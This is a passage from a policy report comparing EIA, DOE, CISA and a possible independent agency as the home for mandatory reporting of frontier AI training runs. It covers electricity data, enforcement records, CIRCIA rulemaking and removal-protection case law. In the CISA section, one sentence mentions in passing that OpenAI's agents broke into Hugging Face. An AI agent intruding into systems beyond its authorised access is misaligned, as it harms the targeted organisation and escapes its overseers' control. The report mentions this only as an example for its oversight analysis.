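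Data centers are a new subject for EIA. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA 2026). In April its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley that the agency planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

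EIA proposed the survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. It would go to data centers designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, and EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) calculates that each response would take about 8.7 hours, compared with roughly 330 hours a year per company in BIS's 2024 proposal. The notice does not settle whether companies would have to respond, despite Abbey's letter. Comments close on January 26, 2027.

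The developer with 120,000 chips could hardly escape a survey with a one-megawatt threshold. Its chips alone draw 84 megawatts. But the form would reveal little about its training:

- The 24-day run would use about 48,000 megawatt-hours. If the chips stayed equally busy all year, they would use about 736,000, so the run would account for less than 7% of the annual total.
- Serving customers for those 24 days would have used almost as much power.
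- The 2027 survey would cover energy use in 2026, so EIA would receive the figures months after the run had ended.

Confidentiality law is also an obstacle. EIA would publish the answers only as totals and collect them under a 2018 law that generally bars an agency from using one company's answers for anything except statistics. An EIA analyst who noticed a huge site with no compute report could not simply pass its name to an enforcement office. Congress could create an exception, but companies might then answer less carefully, which would make the survey's statistics less reliable.

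Utilities' records may be more useful because they name the customer. On December 1, 2026, Congress passed a bill that tells EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual questionnaire for electric utilities, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. EIA publishes most Form 861 answers for each utility. It may or may not identify individual sites, depending on how it rewrites the form.

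The same report describes a registry of large electricity customers that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved for the region of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Utilities there must report customers that use 50 megawatts or more. The registry should be fairly hard to evade because the utility does the reporting. PJM also wants authority to cut large users' supply in shortages (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026), so it has its own reasons to keep the list accurate.

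A 50-megawatt threshold would catch the example cluster. About 44,000 Blackwell chips could reach 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and at roughly 1,000 watts each they would draw 44 megawatts before cooling. If chips become more efficient, a reportable cluster could draw less than 50 megawatts. A data center that generates all its own power might also have no utility to report it.

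More detailed electricity data would help identify training runs. Senators Warren and Hawley asked EIA to collect hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals, according to Warren's office. A cluster serving the public is usually busier in the daytime, while a training run tends to keep the chips near full load day and night. Several weeks of steady power use could give an investigator reason to ask questions, but it would not be proof, since an operator can fill quiet hours with other work.

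In late October Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would go further than EIA's survey. It would require data centers to disclose who owns them and how much energy and water they use, and EIA would publish this information. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to Edwards (2026), *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*. The bill responds to complaints about electricity costs and water, but its ownership data could also help an agency find large clusters whose operators had not filed reports.

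Besides EIA, DOE could draw on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where researchers estimate national data center electricity consumption from planned equipment shipments and models of each device's power use. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers will use 11.8% of the country's electricity by 2030. An agency checking for missing reports could similarly compare the chips sellers delivered to a region with the power utilities supplied there, then look for undeclared sites. DOE has also shown interest in following individual projects. In October it urged PJM to track continuously whether planned sites opened, shrank or fell through, according to Howland (2026) in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

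All this could give an agency a good list of places to inspect. But EIA might struggle to take on more work, because it lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees in early 2025 and dropped a major international forecast that year.

### Enforcement against contractors and outside companies

DOE mainly polices organizations that it pays. A 1988 law lets it fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules, and its investigators examine accidents, publish notices of violation and order corrections. But it often punishes a contractor by cutting its fee. In 2014 a drum that workers at Los Alamos had packed incorrectly burst in an underground waste site in New Mexico and released radiation. DOE cut the fee of the company running Los Alamos by about $57 million. It later issued a notice of violation but added no fine because it had already withheld the money.

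That is a serious penalty, and DOE did not have to win a lawsuit to impose it. But DOE could not do the same to a frontier developer whose income comes mostly from private customers. DOE officials can also normally enter a government-owned laboratory and ask for its records, whereas the operator of a private data center may demand a warrant or subpoena.

DOE has more legal authority over outside companies when they share nuclear technology abroad. Under rules known as Part 810, American companies need the Secretary's permission to give certain help to foreign nuclear programs. For less sensitive work in approved countries, a company can start without asking first, then report to DOE within 30 days. A compute law might require similar notice, but the developer's 24-day run would be over before such a report was due.

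The program has often taken more than a year to grant individual permissions, and it has seldom punished anyone. The best-known criminal case concerned Allen Ho, an engineer who recruited American experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company without DOE's permission. Ho pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence. The FBI investigated the case with DOE's help, and the Justice Department prosecuted it. It was the first case of its kind, more than sixty years after Congress passed the underlying law. DOE has since set up a procedure for civil fines but has little experience using it against large companies.

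The department's best record as an ordinary regulator comes from household appliances. Manufacturers must certify that refrigerators, air conditioners and other products meet its efficiency standards, and DOE can test the products and fine companies for each one that fails. The Chinese manufacturer Midea agreed to pay about $4.5 million in one of the larger settlements. So DOE can run a compulsory reporting system for private companies, check what they file and penalize them. But the stakes are much lower than in BIS's $300 million case against Seagate, and the office that enforces the appliance standards has no connection with the laboratories or NNSA. Its work is also politically exposed, since the Trump administration set out in 2025 to weaken or repeal dozens of DOE rules, many of them on appliances.

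FERC is a much tougher enforcer. In 2013 it made JPMorgan pay $410 million over alleged manipulation of electricity markets. FERC is legally part of DOE, but it is an independent commission, and the Secretary does not run its investigations. If a law required companies to send compute reports to the Secretary of Energy, FERC's investigators would therefore not receive them under that law.

The science offices are even less likely to supply enforcement staff. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a guide with figures from 2024, describes the Office of Science as non-regulatory and DOE's office for emerging technologies as unlikely to regulate. DOE would have to create a new unit of federal employees, probably with lawyers from the appliance program and technical help from the laboratories' contractors.

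### The Genesis Mission

DOE's relationship with AI companies became much closer after President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. DOE leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within ten years by using AI. By its first anniversary it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Companies and other partners had also contributed AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion, or 250 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

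In December 2025, DOE signed agreements with 24 organizations to take part. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, all of which would probably have to file compute reports. The list also included companies whose records an auditor would need: Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, which supply DOE's new machines, and the cloud companies Amazon Web Services and CoreWeave.

DOE has other ties to the industry. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, as places where private companies could build AI data centers and power plants. It has also lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft will buy the power. If DOE ran the reporting regime, it might have to investigate a cluster on its own land.

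These ties give DOE some influence over the companies, which want its land, research contracts and help with power. They do not prove that DOE would be lenient, but a developer facing a penalty could remind the Secretary that hundreds of Genesis projects depend on the industry's cooperation. BIS needs little from the exporters that depend on its licenses, so its relationship with them is simpler.

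Genesis also competes for money and attention inside the department. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, leads the mission and formerly ran IBM's research division. He wants Congress to write Genesis into law and spend more on science (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026). In November he rejected reports that the office was diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Even if he is right, Gil controls more of the department's AI expertise than any other official and will be judged by the success of Genesis, so a reporting unit under him would probably come second.

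Congress could put the unit in NNSA instead. By law, NNSA's employees take direction from its leaders and the Secretary, not from other DOE officials, so Gil could not redirect them. But they have little protection from the White House. In February 2025 the administration fired about 300 NNSA employees during wider cuts to the federal workforce. It reversed most of the dismissals within days, after realizing that some of those employees worked on nuclear weapons.

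### Why lawmakers considered DOE

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would create a testing program at DOE but does not explain the choice of department. It calls for classified testing, which DOE is better equipped to do than most civilian agencies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cited DOE's supercomputers and national security research, but predicted that civil liberties groups and industry would question why an energy department should decide which models reach the market. The sponsors also wanted the program to study threats to jobs and civil liberties, subjects on which DOE has no particular expertise.

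The bill's sponsors may have seen DOE as a temporary home for AI oversight. Blumenthal promised only that "a federal entity" would be watching the models, and the Secretary's plan for permanent oversight could recommend a new agency. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would also require the plan to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. So the sponsors expected DOE to design something like a compute reporting regime, even though they did not ask it to run one at first. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee despite the choice of DOE.

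According to Transformer, the lawmakers who considered moving CAISI to DOE in 2026 worried that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. DOE appealed to them because of its national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

The first reason is a good one, particularly for reports that contain nuclear or other classified test results. The agreement with the companies is a weaker argument, because it gives DOE some of the same conflict that the lawmakers hoped to avoid by moving CAISI out of Commerce. NIST also joined the Genesis Mission in August 2026 (NIST 2026), so the move would take CAISI from an agency that participates in the program to the department that runs it.

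## Could the Department of Homeland Security do the job?

None of the bills described earlier would send reports to DHS, but its cybersecurity agency, CISA, is writing one of the broadest reporting rules the federal government has attempted, as required by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CISA also inspected chemical plants and collected mandatory filings from them until Congress let that program expire in 2023. These two programs are the best evidence of how DHS would handle compute reports.

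### What companies would report under CIRCIA

CIRCIA applies to critical infrastructure, which American law defines as systems so vital that losing them would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. The government recognizes 16 sectors, including energy, water, banking and information technology. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, an organization in one of these sectors would have to report if it was too large to count as a small business. That limit ranges by industry from 100 to 1,500 employees or from $2.5 million to $47 million in yearly receipts, according to *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Jaikaran, 2024). The rule would also cover some smaller firms because of what they do, such as making aircraft parts.

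An organization would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment to hackers within 24 hours of making it. An incident is substantial if it causes a serious loss of data or computer systems, endangers the safety of industrial equipment, stops the organization from doing business, or exposes its data through a supplier such as a cloud company. The report would describe the attack and the defenses in place at the time, and the organization would have to keep related records for at least two years.

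This rule would probably cover a large AI developer as an information technology company. If hackers copied its model's weights on the tenth day of the 24-day training run described earlier, the developer would have to tell CISA within 72 hours of realizing this had happened. If nobody attacked the developer, CISA would never hear about the run. The rule also puts the duty to report on the victim. Had it been in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, only Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in, and only if it was large enough.

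### Requests, subpoenas and courts

CIRCIA does not let CISA fine a company for failing to report. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, has the agency proceed in steps:

- If CISA has reason to believe that a company did not report an incident, perhaps from a news story or another agency, it asks the company for information.
- If the company gives no adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena. The director must do this personally.
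- If the company ignores the subpoena, the director may refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue in a federal district court.
- The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

A company cannot appeal the first request, but it has a week to appeal a subpoena in writing, according to Jaikaran. CISA can also ask other agencies to bar the company from federal contracts, and lying in a report is a crime.

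If a compute reporting law copied this procedure and CISA learned of an unreported 24-day run on day 10, the agency could issue a subpoena on day 13 at the earliest, and the company could appeal until day 20. The Justice Department would then have four days to sue before the run ended. CISA would probably get the information eventually, but the company would have little reason to file on time, because a company that loses in court is usually just ordered to hand over what it should have reported.

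The limits on how the government may use the reports are a better model for AI. No regulator may use a report to take action against the company that filed it. The report is exempt from public-records requests, and nobody can use it as evidence in a trial. But the protection covers only the report, so a regulator that learns of the same breach from a whistleblower can still act. If CISA has to subpoena a company, its director may pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators.

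This gives companies a reason to answer before the subpoena arrives, but less reason to report promptly, because a company that waits for CISA's first request and answers it keeps the protection. A compute law could fix this by protecting only reports filed on time.

Similar limits would address the problem that the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic created: a developer that reports a weakness may give the government grounds to cut off its model. But they would also restrict officials who read about a dangerous model and want to act. CIRCIA compromises by letting agencies use reports to respond to cyber threats, prevent specific harm to people or the economy, and investigate crimes. A compute law could likewise allow emergency action based on a report but not fines. The line would be harder to draw than in CIRCIA because the danger might come from the reporting company's own product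 rather than from someone else's attack.

### The rulemaking since 2022

President Biden signed CIRCIA on March 15, 2022. The law gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA held ten public meetings around the country and sessions for particular industries, then published its proposal on April 4, 2024, about three weeks late. It accepted comments until July 3, a month longer than it first planned, according to Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024).

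CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), estimated that it would apply to 316,244 organizations, which would file 210,525 reports by 2033. The total cost would be $2.6 billion over 11 years. Industry would pay $1.4 billion, mostly for learning what the rule required and keeping records, and the government would pay $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 per report.

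Many companies objected that they already report the same incidents elsewhere. A federal council had found more than 50 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, according to Jaikaran. CISA proposed to excuse a company that gives another agency similar information, but only if CISA and that agency have signed an agreement. The law firm Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* said the proposal greatly expanded reporting without harmonizing it with existing duties. This criticism seems fair. A single incident at a utility could still require reports to several agencies with different deadlines, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a fall 2026 post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

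Commenters also contested which organizations and incidents the rule should cover, how quickly organizations should report and how many records they should keep, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It held more meetings with industry in 2026 and lost time to a DHS shutdown, then set September as its new target, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In late September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

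CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House does not appear to have cleared it by early December, and the rule's text is not public. After publishing the rule, CISA planned to give Congress time to review it before it took effect. Companies are therefore unlikely to file the first mandatory reports before 2027, five years after Congress passed the law.

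In the meantime, no CISA rule requires private companies to report cyber incidents, although the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, has required pipeline operators to do so since 2021. BIS surveyed AI developers much faster, but it used an existing power to question a few companies, and it never finished its own rule.

### Hundreds of thousands of filers, or fifteen

CIRCIA and a compute reporting regime would differ greatly in size. The table compares the proposals CISA and BIS made in 2024.

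| | CIRCIA, as proposed | Compute reporting, as BIS proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations covered | 316,244 | 0 to 15 |
| Reports per year | About 26,000, if filed evenly from 2026 to 2033 | Up to 60 |
| Reason for reporting | A cyber incident or ransom payment | A large training run or cluster, current or planned |
| Timing | 72 or 24 hours after the event | Quarterly, covering the next six months |
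| Position of the filer | Victim of an attack | Company describing its own activity |

CISA would receive about 70 CIRCIA reports on an average day, more than an AI program might receive in a year. Much of the delay probably comes from this scale, since CISA has had to write definitions that work for hospitals, banks and water utilities. A compute rule would affect far fewer companies, and no other federal agency collects the same information, so most of the complaints about duplication would disappear. So the missed deadlines are weaker evidence against CISA than they seem.

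But the experience CISA is gaining is less relevant to compute reports. It is preparing to search thousands of fairly short reports for patterns, such as the same malicious software turning up at twenty hospitals. A few specialists would have to read each compute report closely and check it against sales and electricity records. CISA's staff also usually deal with companies that want help after an attack, whereas a developer reporting a training run may fear that the government will interfere with it.

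It is also harder to write a reporting rule for planned training than for breaches, because a developer may revise its plans every week and the rule has to define when a plan is firm enough to report. One solution is to borrow CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline and count from the start of the run. In the earlier example, a developer that decided on April 20 to start training at once might not have told BIS until July 15. With a 72-hour deadline, the government would know by April 23, with 21 days of the run left.

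Other parts of CIRCIA would carry over with little change. A duty to keep training logs for two years would let auditors check a report long after the run. CISA also proposed a web form that adapts its questions to the answers, which would be safer and easier to use than the emailed notices in BIS's proposal. CIRCIA lets a company have another firm file its report, and a similar rule could let a cloud operator report for the customer renting its chips.

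### The chemical plant program

DHS's chemical program was closer to compute reporting in one respect, because companies reported what they had on their own sites. Congress authorized it in 2006 to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and sabotage. A site that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals had to fill out an online questionnaire. DHS used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers it belonged in. The company then wrote a security plan for each high-risk site, and inspectors visited the site before DHS approved the plan.

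The program's early years went badly. By late 2011, more than four years after DHS issued the rules, it had not approved a single security plan, according to a leaked internal memo. The program's managers, who wrote the memo, blamed hurried hiring and a shortage of staff with the right skills. In 2013 the GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the backlog of about 3,100 plans.

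DHS did much better than that and cleared the backlog by 2018. Managers simplified the reviews, and in 2014 Congress gave the program a four-year authorization, which made planning easier. A compute program would have far fewer filers, but an agency could easily repeat the original mistake by collecting detailed reports before hiring anyone who could judge them.

DHS also had trouble finding companies that did not file. In April 2013 a fire and explosion at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company had stored far more ammonium nitrate than the amount that required a filing, but it had never sent DHS the questionnaire. DHS did not know the site existed, although Texas officials had a record of the chemical. After the explosion, DHS began comparing its list with those of other agencies.

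Filed reports were not always reliable either. In 2015 the GAO estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 sites with toxic chemicals had misreported how far a release could spread. DHS used those figures to assign the tiers but had not been checking them. Many of the errors were probably honest, since the calculation was technical. Developers could make similar mistakes when counting operations, especially if the rule did not specify the precision of the numbers.

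By 2023 the program worked fairly well. It covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, and its inspectors carried out around 160 inspections a month, finding at least one security gap in more than a third of them. DHS therefore has more practice than CAISI or BIS at sending its own inspectors into private plants, but a chemical inspector who checks fences, cameras and visitor logs could not verify a training run.

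In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the authority expired on July 28. CISA could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, inspect them or enforce their security plans. It also stopped checking workers' names, about 9,000 a month, against the government's terrorist watch list. CISA continued to offer voluntary advice. It kept old filings from the program, and in January 2024 hackers broke into the system that held them.

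Congress went at least two years without reviving the program. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 AI bill would also expire, after seven years. A compute program under that bill could therefore end the same way, even if it had broad support and no matter which agency ran it. Permanent authority would avoid the problem, and Congress could still require a review every few years.

### Staff and leadership

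CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025. By August 2026, nearly 1,000 had resigned or been dismissed, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). They included David Stern, the main figure behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. House Democrats asked the GAO to study how the losses had affected the agency, noting that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost expertise.

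The administration now says it wants to rebuild CISA. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs and said, "We are about half-staffed from what we need to be." By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). They would replace only about a quarter of the people who left. Acting Director Nick Andersen's hiring priorities were cybersecurity, infrastructure security, emergency communications and field staff, and a new AI reporting unit would compete with all of them for recruits. Carrying out the CIRCIA rule will also require staff soon, if the White House approves it.

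Even after the cuts, CISA has roughly 80 times as many employees as CAISI. Many hold security clearances and investigate sophisticated attacks, so they could judge a developer's account of how it protects its weights. But few are likely to have trained a large model, so CISA would need the same outside help or expensive hires as BIS to assess the rest of the developer's report.

Money is less of a problem. Congress gave CISA about $3 billion for 2025, more than ten times BIS's budget, and a unit of a few dozen people would be a minor expense. But the administration asked to cut nearly $500 million of that for 2026, and a new program without its own budget line could easily be cut in a later year.

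CISA's leadership has also been unstable. The last Senate-confirmed director, Jen Easterly, left in January 2025, and three acting directors followed over the next 20 months. *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the head of CISA's infrastructure security division moved to Cairncross's office in June 2026. An acting director can sign a subpoena, but a company planning to resist it might expect the next director to drop the case.

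### The dispute over elections and speech

CISA has been a political target since its early days. In November 2020 President Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, who had said publicly that the election was secure. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate Krebs. That month, CISA was planning to cut about 1,300 employees and contractors, and the White House was still angry about what it saw as the agency's role in suppressing conservative views (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*).

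The grievance has some basis. Around the 2020 election, CISA passed reports of false claims about voting to social media companies, which sometimes removed the posts. CISA's defenders say the companies made their own decisions and that lies about polling places can stop people from voting. In 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the government's contacts with these companies without deciding whether officials had acted unlawfully. Still, people can reasonably object to a security agency taking part in decisions about what citizens may post.

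Compute reports have nothing to do with elections, but CISA could easily face the same argument over AI. Some Republicans already suspect that AI developers build political bias into their models. If CISA received red-team results, which may describe what a model refuses to say, these Republicans could again accuse it of policing speech. A law could reduce this risk by limiting the reports to security and dangerous capabilities, but DOE would be a much less natural target for the accusation.

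Disputes elsewhere in DHS also affect CISA. The department includes the immigration agencies, and a fight over immigration enforcement led to the 2026 shutdown that delayed the CIRCIA rule. Another such dispute could stop a compute program at DHS.

Paul, who has said he would like to eliminate CISA, has chaired the Senate committee that oversees DHS since January 2025. His chairmanship should end when control of Congress changes in January 2027, which would make a bill naming DHS easier to advance. But a single senator can still block quick passage, as Paul did with the chemical program before he was chairman.

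Congress has also been slow to renew a law that supports much of CISA's voluntary work. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and public-records requests when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress then restored it through short extensions with further brief gaps, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It next expires on December 11, 2026, according to the newsletter CyberEyeQ. CIRCIA's protections for mandatory reports come from a separate law and have no expiry date, and the protections in a compute law shouldn't have one either.

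### An agency that infrastructure operators already know

The best argument for CISA is that a company would get help with security in return for its report. CISA is the government's main contact for the information technology and communications industries. It scans companies' networks for weaknesses for free, and its field advisers visit sites to discuss physical security. A report showing where a cluster is and how the developer protects the weights would give CISA the information it needs to help defend them. If hackers attacked one developer, CISA could warn the others. Mascellino reports Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that what one organization detects can protect another.

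BIS and the proposed AI offices in the Commerce Department offer companies much less of this. The argument holds for the security part of a report, but not for the number of operations in a run or the results of a biological test. CISA could not use those to protect the company, and it has no special ability to interpret them.

Like NIST, CISA depends on voluntary cooperation, which could also make it reluctant to penalize anyone. One case suggests that DHS would at least criticize a powerful company. In 2024 its Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts, blamed Microsoft's poor security for a Chinese break-in to senior officials' email. Microsoft cooperated with the review even though the board had no subpoena power. But in January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese attacks on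 American phone companies. The dismissals also ended a DHS board on AI whose members had included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

#### Gold Eagle

On July 14, 2026, the administration launched Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump's June order created. It is a more direct test of CISA's relationship with AI companies. Gold Eagle collects the software flaws that companies and agencies find with AI, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It sends some of them to a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helps software makers fix the flaws before anyone publishes them. CISA already used that platform for its own program, according to K&L Gates.

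Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, and participation is voluntary. In August 2026, experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organizations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

CISA contributes to Gold Eagle, but the Treasury manages it, according to CyberScoop. CISA specializes in software vulnerabilities, so this choice is odd if CISA is the natural place for AI companies to send sensitive reports. The administration may have wanted to start with banks, which the Treasury knows well, or to use Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's influence while CISA was short of staff. Neither reason shows that CISA would do the work badly, but both suggest that companies and other departments would not automatically treat it as the lead agency on AI.

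When the administration launched Gold Eagle, it had not specified who would run the program from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Two weeks later, K&L Gates advised companies not to assume that the 2015 law's protections would cover what they submitted. Companies can wait for answers before joining a voluntary program, but if compute reporting were compulsory, the government would need to settle these points before the first report was due.

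## Would a new independent agency do better?

BIS, CAISI, DOE and CISA all answer to a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire. A new independent agency would not report to a secretary, and Congress could once have made its leaders hard to dismiss. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for almost any agency that writes and enforces rules. A new agency could still have a single mission and better pay for experts, but it would take a year or two to set up and would probably not be much more independent of the president than an office in the Commerce Department.

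### What made an agency independent

Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan described the classic design of an independent agency in her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025). Several members from both parties run the agency, their terms end in different years, and the president can dismiss them only for a good reason, which the law usually defines as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A president who merely disliked a decision had to wait for seats to open.

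This design often came with two other features. Most agencies send their budget requests to the White House budget office, which can cut the requests before Congress sees them, but some independent agencies also send their own figures directly to Congress. And under a 1993 executive order, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the budget office, reviews the departments' important rules before publication, but independent agencies were exempt.

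Suppose an agency wanted to subpoena a developer whose chief executive had just visited the White House. The president could immediately order the commerce secretary to drop it. Under the old design, he could have complained to a commission and perhaps named a new chair, but he could not have removed the majority that voted for the subpoena.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but the only method of removal it describes is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's consent before firing a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it allowed a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a legal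 cause. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court sided with the executor because it thought the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the executive. Congress later created dozens of agencies whose leaders had similar protection from being fired.

The Court narrowed the exception long before it overruled the case. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection against removal for members of a board that oversees auditors. In *Seila Law* (2020) it ruled that the president could fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) at will, and a year later it applied the same reasoning to the head of a housing finance agency, as Ballotpedia recounts. After these rulings, only expert commissions without substantial executive power and some lower-ranking officials could still be protected.

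In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and a district court ordered the government to let her keep working. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three and sent the case back. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and files lawsuits, so the president must be able to fire its members at will. He added that the Court was overruling anything left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the president's power to fire FTC members.

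### What protection remains

The Court struck down only the FTC's for-cause removal protection. Dozens of other agencies have similar provisions, which now "appear to be on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection, while *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The difference matters little here, because the Fed's special position rests on the history of the country's early national banks, which an AI agency does not share.

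Roberts left a second opening, for bodies that exercise no executive power at all. It looks more promising for compute reports but may not cover them. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate, which could describe an agency that only gathers information. But his examples of executive power included the FTC's authority to decide what documents a company must file before it buys another company. A rule on what a developer must file before a training run would be nearly the same.

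Congress could try to stay within the opening by writing the thresholds, questions and deadlines into the statute. A congressional office like the GAO would receive and analyze the reports, and the Justice Department would sue companies that did not file. The office's head might then keep some protection from removal. But only Congress could update the thresholds, and an attorney general whom the president can fire would decide whether to sue. The courts might also decide that collecting compulsory reports from companies is itself executive work. This arrangement could keep Congress informed, but it would enforce the reporting duty weakly.

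If Congress gave a new commission the old protection from dismissal, the Court would probably strike down that clause and leave the rest of the law in force, as it has done before. Companies would still have to report, but to people the president could dismiss. Protection for ordinary staff is also less certain than before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, calling some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad". The Court did not decide whether a president can directly fire officials appointed by an agency's own leaders.

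According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision (a quorum), or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. These rules would make it harder for a president's allies to misuse the agency. They would also make it easier for a president to block decisions, by firing enough members to break the quorum.

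### White House review of rules

Trump had already removed another part of the old design. Executive Order 14215, signed on February 18, 2025, requires independent agencies to send OIRA their significant draft rules. The budget director can also set performance standards for the agencies' leaders and adjust how the agencies spend the money Congress gave them. The agencies' lawyers need permission to depart from the president's or attorney general's reading of the law. The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy.

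A compute reporting rule would cost companies little, but it would probably still count as significant because it raises new questions of policy. A commission that wanted to lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25 would first have to persuade OIRA, and developers could make their own case to OIRA in private meetings. The review can take three months or more. CISA's incident reporting rule had been under review for about two months by early December 2026.

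Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office must approve most federal forms that go to ten or more people or companies, which would include a compute reporting form. An independent commission can still override a refusal by majority vote, but since *Slaughter*, the president could fire commissioners who voted to do so.

A later president could revoke the order. Some review is also useful, because OIRA could notice, for example, that a new form duplicated one BIS already used.

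### Two technical bodies under pressure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, is the obvious model for an expert AI regulator. It has five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and a staff of well over 2,000, including inspectors who work permanently at each nuclear plant. Industry fees cover nearly all of its budget.

In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, cut staff and rewrite its rules by November 2026. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. E&E News then reported, citing unnamed sources, that a representative of the White House's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that other departments had tested. In September the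 two remaining Democratic commissioners told senators they thought they could be fired for decisions the administration disliked.

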